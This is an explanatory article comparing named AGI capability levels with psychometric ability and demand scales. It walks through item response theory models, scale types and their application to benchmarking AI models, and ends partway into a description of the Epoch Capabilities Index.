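# Ability and demand scales as alternatives to named AI levels

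## What do named AI levels say, and what would a scale say instead?

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems need a way to state how capable a system is. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems, called items. Testers count how many items a system gets right. One way to summarize these counts is to give the whole system a named level, which is a label such as "Competent" or "Expert" from a short ordered list. An alternative, which grew out of psychometrics (the science of testing people), measures several abilities separately. Its users rate how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, each item demands, and then place the system on a continuous scale for each ability.

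### The "Levels of AGI" scheme

A widely cited scheme of named levels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They argued for a series of stages instead of a single threshold. Their scheme is a grid in which the rows give depth, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and the columns give breadth. A narrow system handles one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

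| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none yet |
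| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none yet |

The example systems reflect the state of AI in 2023 and early 2024, and Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate. A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of people in a comparison group, so the choice of group matters. From "Competent" upwards, the group is adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English.

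A general system takes its level from the standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most of them, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they labelled the models "Emerging AGI" overall. They also suggested that developers publish the mix of levels in each model's documentation, thereby conceding that the label alone leaves out a good deal.

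The level also depends on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the pictures it can produce, but noted that it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work.

Morris and colleagues proposed their levels without a test. They left open which tasks should count towards generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory, such as knowing when to ask for help. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, and declined to name a figure. They also did not settle whether the people in the comparison may use tools. These choices can change a system's level. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks. It is Competent if the required number is 80, but Emerging if it is 90. A different list of 100 tasks might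 also change its level.

Later assessments have made similar criticisms. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI against a set of criteria, credits the scheme with treating breadth explicitly. But it also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that no established procedure governs revisions to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed graded levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, they objected that Morris and colleagues had made generality a yes-or-no property.

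In early 2026 researchers still had no agreed measurement. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". A month later Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a DeepMind group with three members who co-wrote the 2023 scheme, wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the field still had no clear framework for measuring progress.

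Other companies use their own lists. OpenAI's runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reproduced the list from a Bloomberg report.

### What a level leaves out

Calling one AI system Expert and another Competent ranks the two systems as wholes. The ranking is useful because it fits in a headline or a statute, and readers who know nothing about benchmarks can see which system is ahead. But it holds only over most tasks, and the labels don't identify the exceptions. The Competent system may well be better at a particular task, since the scheme allows it to be Superhuman there and the Expert system to fall short of Expert.

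Average scores have the same problem as named levels. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics exam. Someone who knows only that score has to forecast a 79.8% chance of success on every problem in the exam, from the easiest to the hardest.

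The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item the system gets right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen item it gets wrong. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A named level, taken alone, gives every item the same forecast, so it scores exactly 0.5. So does the overall figure when a framework such as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) rates a system between 0 and 100%.

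### Abilities set against demands

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work illustrates the alternative with a toy case. A system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task demands those abilities at levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the demands on the first, third and fourth abilities, but the forecast is failure because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2.

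The system's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25, which looks like a comfortable margin. A different system with abilities (1, 5, 2, 1) has the same mean and should pass the task. The original system should also pass a different task with demands (0, 1, 3, 1), which has the same mean as the first task. The means are identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing each ability with the corresponding demand. This comparison also shows that a stronger second ability, or a version of the task that requires less of it, would change the outcome for the original pair.

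The toy case assumes that a surplus in one ability cannot make up for a shortage in another. Some real abilities probably can make up for each other, and psychologists call these compensatory. For example, a system with a great deal of relevant knowledge may succeed with less reasoning. How much one ability can make up for another has to be measured.

Four terms in this example need exact meanings, because everyday usage blurs them.

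Performance is the share of a given set of items that a system gets right, so it changes when the set changes. Ability is a property that testers infer about the system alone. Zhou and colleagues define it in their glossary as the demand level of items on which the system has a 0.5 chance of being correct. A system with an ability of 4 therefore gets only about half of level-4 items right, more of the easier items and fewer of the harder ones.

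The scores of one model that Zhou and colleagues tested show how much performance can differ from ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, got 90.5% on GSM8K (school-level math word problems), 59.1% on GPQA (hard science questions), and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH (olympiad problems). All four are treated as tests of reasoning, so judging by performance, the model could be called excellent or very bad at reasoning depending on the test.

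The model's estimated abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning, and these do not change from one benchmark to the next. A typical GSM8K item requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, well below the model's abilities. Typical items in the hard part of OlymMATH require around 4, and in places 5, which is at or beyond the limit of its abilities. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems, but the model did slightly worse on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

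The comparison can also help predict how a model's scores would change if its abilities were different. Zhou and colleagues argue that lowering the model's quantitative reasoning to 3 would barely reduce its GSM8K score, while lowering it to 1 would reduce the score greatly. They estimated the abilities from a separate collection of items, so the agreement between those abilities and the four benchmark scores doesn't merely restate the scores. Still, one model on four benchmarks is only an illustration.

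An item's difficulty is a single number for how hard it is, whereas a demand is how much of one particular ability it requires, so an item has as many demands as there are abilities on the list. Zhou and colleagues give two items that could easily be about equally difficult but make different demands. One is the Sally-Anne task, a puzzle from child psychology in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest it may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The other is a chain of statements of the form "all A are B", from which the solver has to work out how A and E are related. It may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

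An item can also become more difficult while its demand for a given ability stays the same. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise that combines ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system with a 95% chance of getting each addition right, and independent errors, would pass about 60% of the time, yet the exercise requires no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition. Conversely, turning an open question into a multiple-choice one makes it easier without lowering the demand, because a guess may succeed.

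An item's demand profile lists how much it demands of each ability, and a benchmark's demand profile summarises the demands of its items. A system's ability profile lists its level on each of the same abilities. In Zhou and colleagues' method, both kinds of profile have 18 entries, because raters score each item with 18 rubrics, which are written descriptions of what each level of demand looks like.

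### Four kinds of scale

Named levels and scales both assign ordered values to AI systems, so readers need to know what they can do with those values. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946), gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how freely the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, so any consistent relabelling works. An ordinal scale ranks things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers can change as long as the order stays the same. An interval scale has equal steps but a zero chosen for convenience. In Centigrade, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

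Named levels form an ordinal scale. Renumbering the five levels 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50 would lose no information, so "two levels up" has no fixed size, and progress from Competent to Expert is not comparable with progress from Expert to Exceptional. The percentiles behind the labels rank a system against people, but they do not measure how much better someone at the 99th percentile is than someone at the 90th. They also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A system that barely beats the best human and one that beats everybody by a wide margin are both Superhuman, and the scheme's own table already places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at that level.

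Stevens observed that, strictly speaking, averages are not valid on ordinal scales, though he acknowledged that psychologists often got useful results from them. Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers, aims for an interval scale. The zero on that scale is set by convention, and abilities can be negative.

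Zhou and colleagues want a ratio scale, where 0 means no demand and an item at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. That is a strong claim to base on whole-number ratings from 0 to 5. They concede that the spacing between levels follows a rule of thumb and still needs proper calibration.

Some uses of a profile don't depend on that claim. The forecast in the toy case only requires abilities and demands to share an order, because 2 stays below 4 however the scale is stretched, as long as both sides are stretched in the same way. Estimating a numerical chance of success also requires meaningful distances on the scale, because the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve uses the difference between ability and demand. Only statements like "twice as demanding" require a true zero.

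Even in the modest use, a profile is harder to read than a level. It gives the reader 18 numbers instead of one word, and two systems have no simple order if each scores higher than the other on some scales. The case for switching therefore depends on whether profiles predict success on new tasks better than a level or a single score does, and on how much clarity people lose.

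## How does item response theory put systems and questions on one scale?

A system's score depends on which items it faces, and an item's measured difficulty can depend on who answers it. Classical test theory, the older approach in psychometrics, describes an item by the share of test takers who get it right, so the same item looks easier when a stronger group takes the test. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that even a plain count of right answers assumes every item contributes equally to the total.

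Item response theory (IRT) places test takers' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale, and uses a formula to convert the difference between them into a probability of success. Psychometricians developed the theory for people, but the formulas are the same when the test taker is an AI system.

### From one parameter to three

The simplest version has one parameter per item. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed it for the items of an intelligence test. In its modern form the Rasch model is

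P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the probability of a right answer. A system with ability 2 facing an item of difficulty 1 has a margin of 1, and the formula gives 73%. Against an item of difficulty 3 the margin is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. When ability equals difficulty the chance is exactly 50%, as the definition of ability requires.

The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Each extra logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The odds are 1 to 1 at a margin of 0, 2.7 to 1 at a margin of 1 and 7.4 to 1 at a margin of 2, which correspond to chances of success of 50%, 73% and 88%. As the margin grows, the chance approaches 100% but never reaches it.

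The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at separating strong test takers from weak ones. Real items differ. Strong systems may fail a badly worded question almost as often as weak ones do. The two-parameter model therefore multiplies the margin by a second number, the item's discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Raising the discrimination from 1 to 2 changes the chance of success from 73% to 88% at a margin of 1, and from 27% to 12% at a margin of −1. With a discrimination of 0, everyone has a 50% chance and the item carries no information about ability. Published discriminations aren't always directly comparable, because some authors multiply them by an extra constant of about 1.7 in the formula. Under that convention, a discrimination of 1 and a margin of 1 give 85%, not 73%.

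Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, because a test taker with no relevant ability can still guess. The three-parameter model puts a floor under the curve:

P = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A question with four equally plausible options has a floor of 0.25, which raises the chance that a system with ability 2 answers the item of difficulty 1 correctly from 73% to 80%. Zhou and colleagues note that the floor can be higher than chance when some options are obviously wrong. The table shows the chances of a correct answer for a system with ability 2 under each version.

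| Item | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1, no guessing (Rasch) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Discrimination 2, no guessing | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Discrimination 1, floor 0.25 | 80% | 62.5% | 45% |
| Discrimination 2, floor 0.25 | 91% | 62.5% | 34% |

The middle column shows that when guessing is possible, an item's difficulty is no longer the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is halfway between the floor and 1, which *New ITEM response models* (2019) gives as (1 + c)/2 for a floor of c. With a floor of 0.25, a system that succeeds half the time has an ability about 0.7 below the item's difficulty. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) uses the three-parameter model but describes difficulty as the 50% point, which is true only when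 nobody can guess.

For each item, these formulas give a curve that plots the chance of success against ability, which psychometricians call the item characteristic curve. A test taker's characteristic curve instead plots the chance of success against item difficulty, and it falls as difficulty increases.

When items differ in discrimination, their curves can cross. For example, item A might have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and item B difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A system with ability −1 then has a 27% chance on A and 5% on B, while a system with ability 2 has an 88% chance on A and 95% on B. B is harder than A for the weak system but easier for the strong one, even though B has the higher difficulty parameter. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, which matters to the dispute about what kind of scale IRT produces.

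*Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg, 2024) lists the assumptions behind all these models. A single ability must drive the answers. The curve must have the right shape and never fall as ability rises. Answers to different items must be independent of one another once ability is fixed. Items can still correlate strongly across a population, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. The independence assumption rules out any further connection, such as the one between several questions about the same passage. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, met this problem when they had language models grade students' answers, because many answers belonged to the same question. They added a term for how well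 each model handles each question.

Wallmark and colleagues use a test of two items, one in mathematics and one in reading, to argue that the curve must never fall. If curves could rise and fall freely, a single "ability" number could perfectly reproduce all four combinations of right and wrong answers. But the number would be meaningless as a measure of ability, because it would only be a code for which combination occurred.

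### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Testers cannot observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each test taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. They choose the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable.

Suppose two items have known difficulties of 1 and 3, and a system gets one right and one wrong. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of the system's ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. Here that value is 2, because a system with ability 2 has a 73% chance of getting the easier item right and a 27% chance of getting the harder one right, which add up to one expected right answer. The estimate is the same whichever item the system got right, but in the two-parameter model a right answer to a more discriminating item counts for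 more.

The same reasoning works for items. If a system with ability 3 gets an item right and a system with ability 1 gets it wrong, the best estimate of the item's difficulty is 2.

In practice, the abilities and the item parameters are both unknown, and one solution is to estimate them in turn. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a procedure that starts from rough initial values, holds the items fixed to find the best-fitting abilities, then holds those abilities fixed to find the best-fitting item parameters. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Because the formula multiplies discrimination by ability, and both are unknown, the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

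Another common method treats abilities as draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution, and averages over that population while estimating the item parameters. According to Wallmark and colleagues, the bell shape is there mostly to help the fitting procedure converge.

The alternating method cannot give a finite ability estimate for a system that gets every item right, because a higher ability always fits slightly better. The population method can, because its assumed distribution makes extreme abilities improbable and so pulls the estimate towards the middle. Neither method can give a finite difficulty estimate for an item that every system solves, because a lower difficulty always fits slightly better. Analysts have to drop such an item or add an assumption about the difficulties as well.

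Critics such as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had complained that psychometrics could describe only groups. Rasch wanted more than a good fit. He wanted comparisons between items that did not depend on who took the test. Among test takers who got exactly one of two items right, the odds that it was the easier one are exp(the gap between the difficulties) under his model, because ability cancels out. For difficulties of 1 and 3, the odds are 7.4 to 1. A system with ability 2 gets only the easier item right 53% of the time and only the harder one 7% of the time. For a system with ability 0, the figures are 26% and 3.5%. The ratio is 7.4 in both cases, so a tester can estimate the gap in difficulty by counting how many test takers got only the easier item right and how many got only the harder one, without knowing anyone's ability or assuming anything about the population.

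The cancellation holds only if the model is true, but Rasch pointed out that the same property can be used to check the model. The difference in difficulty between two items should be the same among weak and strong test takers. Rasch ran such a check on a related model for errors in reading aloud, grouping children by their total number of misreadings, and reported that the data passed. However, *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared item difficulties across subgroups of people who had completed number series, and removed 6 of the 55 items because their difficulty differed between subgroups.

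Sources appear to disagree about whether item parameters depend on who takes the test. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) repeats the textbook claim that in IRT the characteristics of an item do not depend on the sample of people who answered it. Zhou and colleagues write that the parameters do depend on the population, and that all of them may change if the test takers are very different. The textbook claim holds when the IRT model fits everyone. If one group finds algebra harder than history and another finds the reverse, no single difficulty per item fits both, and estimates from the pooled data are a compromise that depends on the proportion of each group. This is a real risk when the groups are humans and language models, or two generations of models.

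### Linking two tests

The table can have gaps. Loe and colleagues wanted to spare their volunteers from answering all 55 items, so they split them into a form with 30 and a form with 35, with ten items on both. The first form was taken by 396 people and the second by a different 174. The model gives each shared item the same difficulty for both groups, so a single estimation can put all the items and people on one scale.

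Testers who have fitted the two forms separately can link them afterwards. Suppose three shared items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1 on the first form's scale and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on the second's. Subtracting 1.5 from every number on the second scale, abilities included, puts both on the first scale. In the two-parameter model, the second scale may also need stretching or shrinking. The shift would be misleading if one group found the shared items easier for a reason other than ability, such as having seen them before. One of the ten shared items in Loe and colleagues' study failed the subgroup check, which left nine.

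Shared test takers can also connect sets of results. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public collections of results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. One recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. Some models appeared in both, and the joint estimation connected the collections by giving each of these models a single ability. This assumes that a model is equally able under both testing procedures, which is doubtful here because Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in ability between the two.

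### Zero and unit are conventions

The location of zero on the scale is a choice, because adding 5 to every system's ability and every item's difficulty changes no forecast. For example, a system at 2 facing an item at 1 becomes a system at 7 facing an item at 6, but the margin is still 1 and the forecast chance of a correct answer is still 73%. No amount of answer data can therefore show which version is right.

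The unit is also a choice, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the product in the formula unchanged. For the system above, the margin grows from 1 to 2, the discrimination shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the forecast remains 73%. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

Software has to fix the scale by some convention to return an answer. Cong and colleagues set the mean ability and the mean difficulty in their data to zero. Takayama and Shimizu impose two constraints, one to set the zero and one to set the unit, which can be based on either the items or a reference group of test takers.

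The choice of zero and unit affects what a published ability means. Take three systems whose abilities are 0, 1 and 2 on some scale. If the analyst sets the mean to zero, they become −1, 0 and 1. Adding a much stronger system, at 5 on the old scale, raises the mean by 1, so the original three drop to −2, −1 and 0 although they have not changed. If the analyst also divides by the standard deviation, a common way to fix the unit, the gap between the first two systems shrinks from 1.2 to 0.5. Such a scale is population-dependent, meaning that its values change when other systems or items enter the data. Fixing the numbers permanently requires an anchor that sets the zero and the unit from outside the data.

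### Is the scale more than ordinal?

The transformations so far only shift or stretch the scale, as Stevens's interval scale allows. Wallmark and colleagues hold that any transformation that preserves the order of the abilities gives an equally valid model, as long as the curves change to match, and that distances on the scale therefore have no inherent meaning.

Rasch's own paper supplies an example, because it writes the model with products instead of differences. Replace each ability and each difficulty with its exponential. The Rasch formula becomes

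P = ability / (ability + difficulty)

and every forecast stays the same. Systems at 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale are now at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The gaps between them were equal and are now 1.7 and 4.7. A claim that the third system improved on the second by as much as the second improved on the first is true on one scale and false on the other, and the answers cannot decide between them.

Psychometricians disagree about whether IRT models yield an interval scale. Duran Adroher, Prodinger and colleagues (2018), in *All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others*, reviewed 1,337 articles from the health and social sciences. Some authors held that only the Rasch model yields an interval scale, others that IRT models in general do, and others that none does. The phrase "interval scale" appeared in 76% of the articles in the Rasch tradition and in 13% of those in the wider IRT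 tradition. Many authors who held that IRT models in general yield interval scales took this for granted.

The argument for the Rasch model rests on additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when an outcome that depends on two factors, here ability and difficulty, justifies equal-interval scales for both. If the outcome depends only on the difference between them, the data must obey certain ordering rules, called cancellation axioms. Single cancellation requires, among other things, that a stronger group does better than a weaker one on every item. Double cancellation compares three groups on three items. If the weakest group does better on item Y than the middle group does on X, and the middle group does better on Z than the strongest group does on Y, then the weakest group must do better on Z than the strongest group does on X. The two-parameter model lets item curves cross, which breaks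 such rules, so defenders of the Rasch model exclude it.

Sceptics reply that fitting a model does not test these rules. Duran Adroher and colleagues cite several cases in which IRT models fitted data that had no discernible structure beyond an order. *What are we really measuring?* makes the same objection about psychological scales, arguing that nobody has established that psychological attributes have the quantitative structure the models assume.

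Testing these rules requires many test takers. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, give a made-up example in which 72% of people with a total score of 9 solve an item, compared with 69% of people with a score of 14. This violates single cancellation unless the difference is due to chance. In their simulations, the check detected real violations quite consistently with 1,000 test takers but had little power with 250. Takayama and Shimizu estimate that tens or hundreds of distinct models are available for calibrating items, so AI evaluators will often be unable to run the check needed to justify claims of equal intervals.

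To get around this problem, Wallmark and colleagues propose converting the ability scale of any fitted model into bits, the unit information theory uses to measure how surprising an event is. An answer with a probability of one in four carries two bits. The resulting scale has a true zero and lets analysts compare models fitted in quite different ways. But its unit depends on the response probabilities on one particular test, so two unlinked tests still give two separate scales.

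The dispute matters little for forecasting, because every version of the scale gives the same chance of success on every item. It does affect claims about the pace of progress, because ability that rises in a straight line on the first scale accelerates on the exponential one.

### Several abilities at once

Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities and each item several parameters, and the analyst has to decide how the abilities combine.

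In a compensatory model, the contributions of the different abilities add up. *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* gives the standard formula, which multiplies each ability by the item's discrimination for that ability, sums the products, adds a constant for the item, and feeds the result into the S-shaped curve. In a non-compensatory model, the item has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the chances of success for each ability are multiplied together.

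Suppose an item needs both reasoning and knowledge, each with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1. One system has an ability of 2 in both, and another has 4 in reasoning and 0 in knowledge. The compensatory model gives both systems a total margin of 0, and so a 50% chance of success. The non-compensatory model gives the first system a 50% chance on each part, or 25% overall. It gives the second system 88% on reasoning and 12% on knowledge, or about 10% overall. The toy case from Zhou and colleagues, in which one shortfall was enough for failure, is the extreme form of the non-compensatory model.

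The right model depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognizing a person, where a familiar voice can make up for a blurred face. But knowledge about France will not help someone answer a question in French that they cannot read. Data from language tests suggest that a single test can contain both kinds of item. *An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Second Language Listening Comprehension* examined seven items that each needed several skills. A strong skill could offset a weak one in four of them but not in the other three.

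Multidimensional models also make the scale more arbitrary. The analyst always chooses a zero and a unit, but in a model with two abilities that add up, the analyst also chooses what the two abilities are. For example, a system with reasoning 2 and knowledge 1 has a weighted sum of 2.5 on an item with discriminations of 1 and 0.5. The same system can be described by the total of its abilities, 3, and the difference between them, 1. If the item's discriminations are converted to 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is still 2.5, and the same conversion works for every system and item. Right and wrong answers alone therefore cannot show whether the axes are "reasoning" and "knowledge" or "overall strength" and "lean towards reasoning". Somebody has to fix the axes by stating in advance what each item requires.

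### Difficulty from rated demands

The models above are also limited in practice because they learn about an item only from answers to it. If nobody has attempted an item, its column in the table is empty and any difficulty fits equally well. Zhou and colleagues therefore state that IRT cannot predict performance on items that were not part of the estimation. To predict whether a system will cope with a new task, a company would first have to give the task to a range of other systems.

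The psychologist Gerhard Fischer offered a way out in 1973 with the linear logistic test model (LLTM). It keeps the Rasch formula but computes the difficulty of an item instead of estimating it separately. The idea, as Fischer wrote in *The Linear Logistic Test Model* (1995), was to model difficulty as a function of the mental operations that an item involves. Raters first state how much of each operation every item demands. The estimation then finds one weight per operation:

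difficulty = (weight 1 × demand 1) + (weight 2 × demand 2) + … + a constant

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 1.0 and the constant is 0. An item with demands of 2 and 1 has a difficulty of (0.5 × 2) + (1.0 × 1) = 2, so a system with ability 2 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A new item with demands of 4 and 1 has a difficulty of 3, so the same system's chance is 27%, even though nobody has ever answered that item. Answers are needed only to learn the weights, and after that a new item needs only a rating of its demands.

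Psychometricians call the table of rated demands the Q-matrix. In the simplest case, an entry is one if the question requires an operation and zero if it doesn't. In other versions, such as the one in *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*, an entry counts how many times the solver must carry out the operation.

Loe and colleagues applied the LLTM to 49 number series items. They proposed five operations, including noticing that two series are interleaved and spotting a rule that itself changes, as in 1, 2, 4, 7, where the step grows by one each time. With one weight per operation, the model's difficulties correlated at 0.83 with those from an ordinary Rasch analysis, so five weights accounted for 69% of the variation in difficulty. On a test of spatial reasoning, *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* reports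 a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations overstate how well the ratings explain item difficulty. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, took two English tests from earlier LLTM analyses, replaced the experts' ratings with random ones, and refitted the model 1,000 times for each of several proportions of ones and zeros. The random ratings still produced average correlations between 0.50 and 0.55, since a handful of adjustable weights can match some of the variation among about 20 items by chance. The experts' ratings produced a correlation of 0.85 on the listening test, within the top 5% of the random results, and 0.72 on the reading test, just outside it. All of these studies also calculated the correlations on the same items used to estimate the weights, rather than on new ones.

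According to Baghaei and Hohensinn, formal tests of fit almost always reject the LLTM when they compare it with the Rasch model, because the LLTM requires two items with identical ratings to have identical difficulties. A later version adds a random term for whatever the ratings miss, and it fitted Loe and colleagues' data far better. But the size of that term is unknown for a new item. If the new item with a computed difficulty of 3 actually has a difficulty of 4, the system's chance of answering it correctly is 12%, not 27%.

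A further limit of Fischer's model for ability profiles is that it rates items on several demands but gives each system a single ability. With the weights above, an item with demands (4, 0) and an item with demands (0, 2) both have a difficulty of 2, so the model gives any one system the same chance of success on both, even if the system is very good at the first operation and very bad at the second. The weights also come from a whole population of test takers and may change when the population does.

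Cognitive diagnosis models deal with the first of these limits. They also start from a Q-matrix, but they return a list of the skills that each test taker has mastered. In the best-known one, DINA, a test taker who has every skill that an item needs will succeed except for an occasional slip, and anyone who lacks even one can only guess. With a slip rate of 10% and a guessing rate of 20%, the chances of success are 90% and 20%. In its counterpart, DINO, one of the skills is enough. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* describes both. These simple versions record each skill only as mastered or not, so a system that can follow a two-step argument and one that can follow a twenty-step argument may get the same entry for reasoning.

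Measuring a separate, graded ability for each graded demand means estimating many more numbers, and human testing rarely produces enough answers for that. Zhou and colleagues point out that one odd question can distort the result of a 50-item test, which limits how many abilities psychometricians can tell apart. An AI system can answer thousands of items, and each model in their study answered more than 16,000.

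## What happens when item response theory is fitted to AI models?

Researchers began fitting item response theory to AI systems about ten years ago, at first to learn about the quality of test items. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) used answers from human crowd workers to estimate the difficulty of items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. They then placed a language system on the same scale. High accuracy did not always lead to a high ability estimate, because the estimate depends on which items a system gets right as well as how many.

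Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019), in *Item response theory in AI*, applied the method to classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Some items had negative discrimination, meaning that better classifiers were more likely to fail them. If an item has discrimination −1 and difficulty 0, a system with ability 2 has a 12% chance of success and a system with ability −2 has an 88% chance. A mistake in the answer key can make an item's discrimination negative, because good classifiers give the true answer and are marked wrong.

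Later projects used item response theory to test models on fewer items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) estimated a model's score on the roughly 14,000 items of MMLU from 100 well-chosen ones. *metabench* (Kipnis et al., 2025) cut six benchmarks to less than 5% of their combined size. Both rely on item parameters estimated from earlier models' answers to the full benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

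The best-known use of item response theory for AI models today is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It works with whole benchmarks instead of single items and gives each model one number for general capability.

The index was built to deal with gaps in the data. Developers test their models on different benchmarks and abandon old ones once models approach full marks. Plain averages can then rank a weaker model above a stronger one. For example, a model with ability 3 that takes only a test of difficulty 3 scores 50%, while a model with ability 1 that takes only a test of difficulty 0 scores 73%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that averaging fails in such conditions and that item response theory recovers the true abilities. However, much of its data was simulated using the two-parameter model, so item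 response theory had the advantage of matching how those data were generated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. It uses the two-parameter formula but replaces the chance of a right answer with the share of a benchmark that a model gets right. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model scores 50%. Its slope, the counterpart of discrimination, reflects how widely its items vary in difficulty. A model whose ability is 0.5 above a benchmark's difficulty scores 62% if the slope is 1 and 92% if the slope is 5.

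Ho and colleagues chose whole benchmarks because many testers publish only total scores. A drawback is that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. Models with three or fewer scores were left out. Fitting means choosing the 253 free parameters that bring the predicted scores closest to the known ones, with a small penalty on large parameter values.

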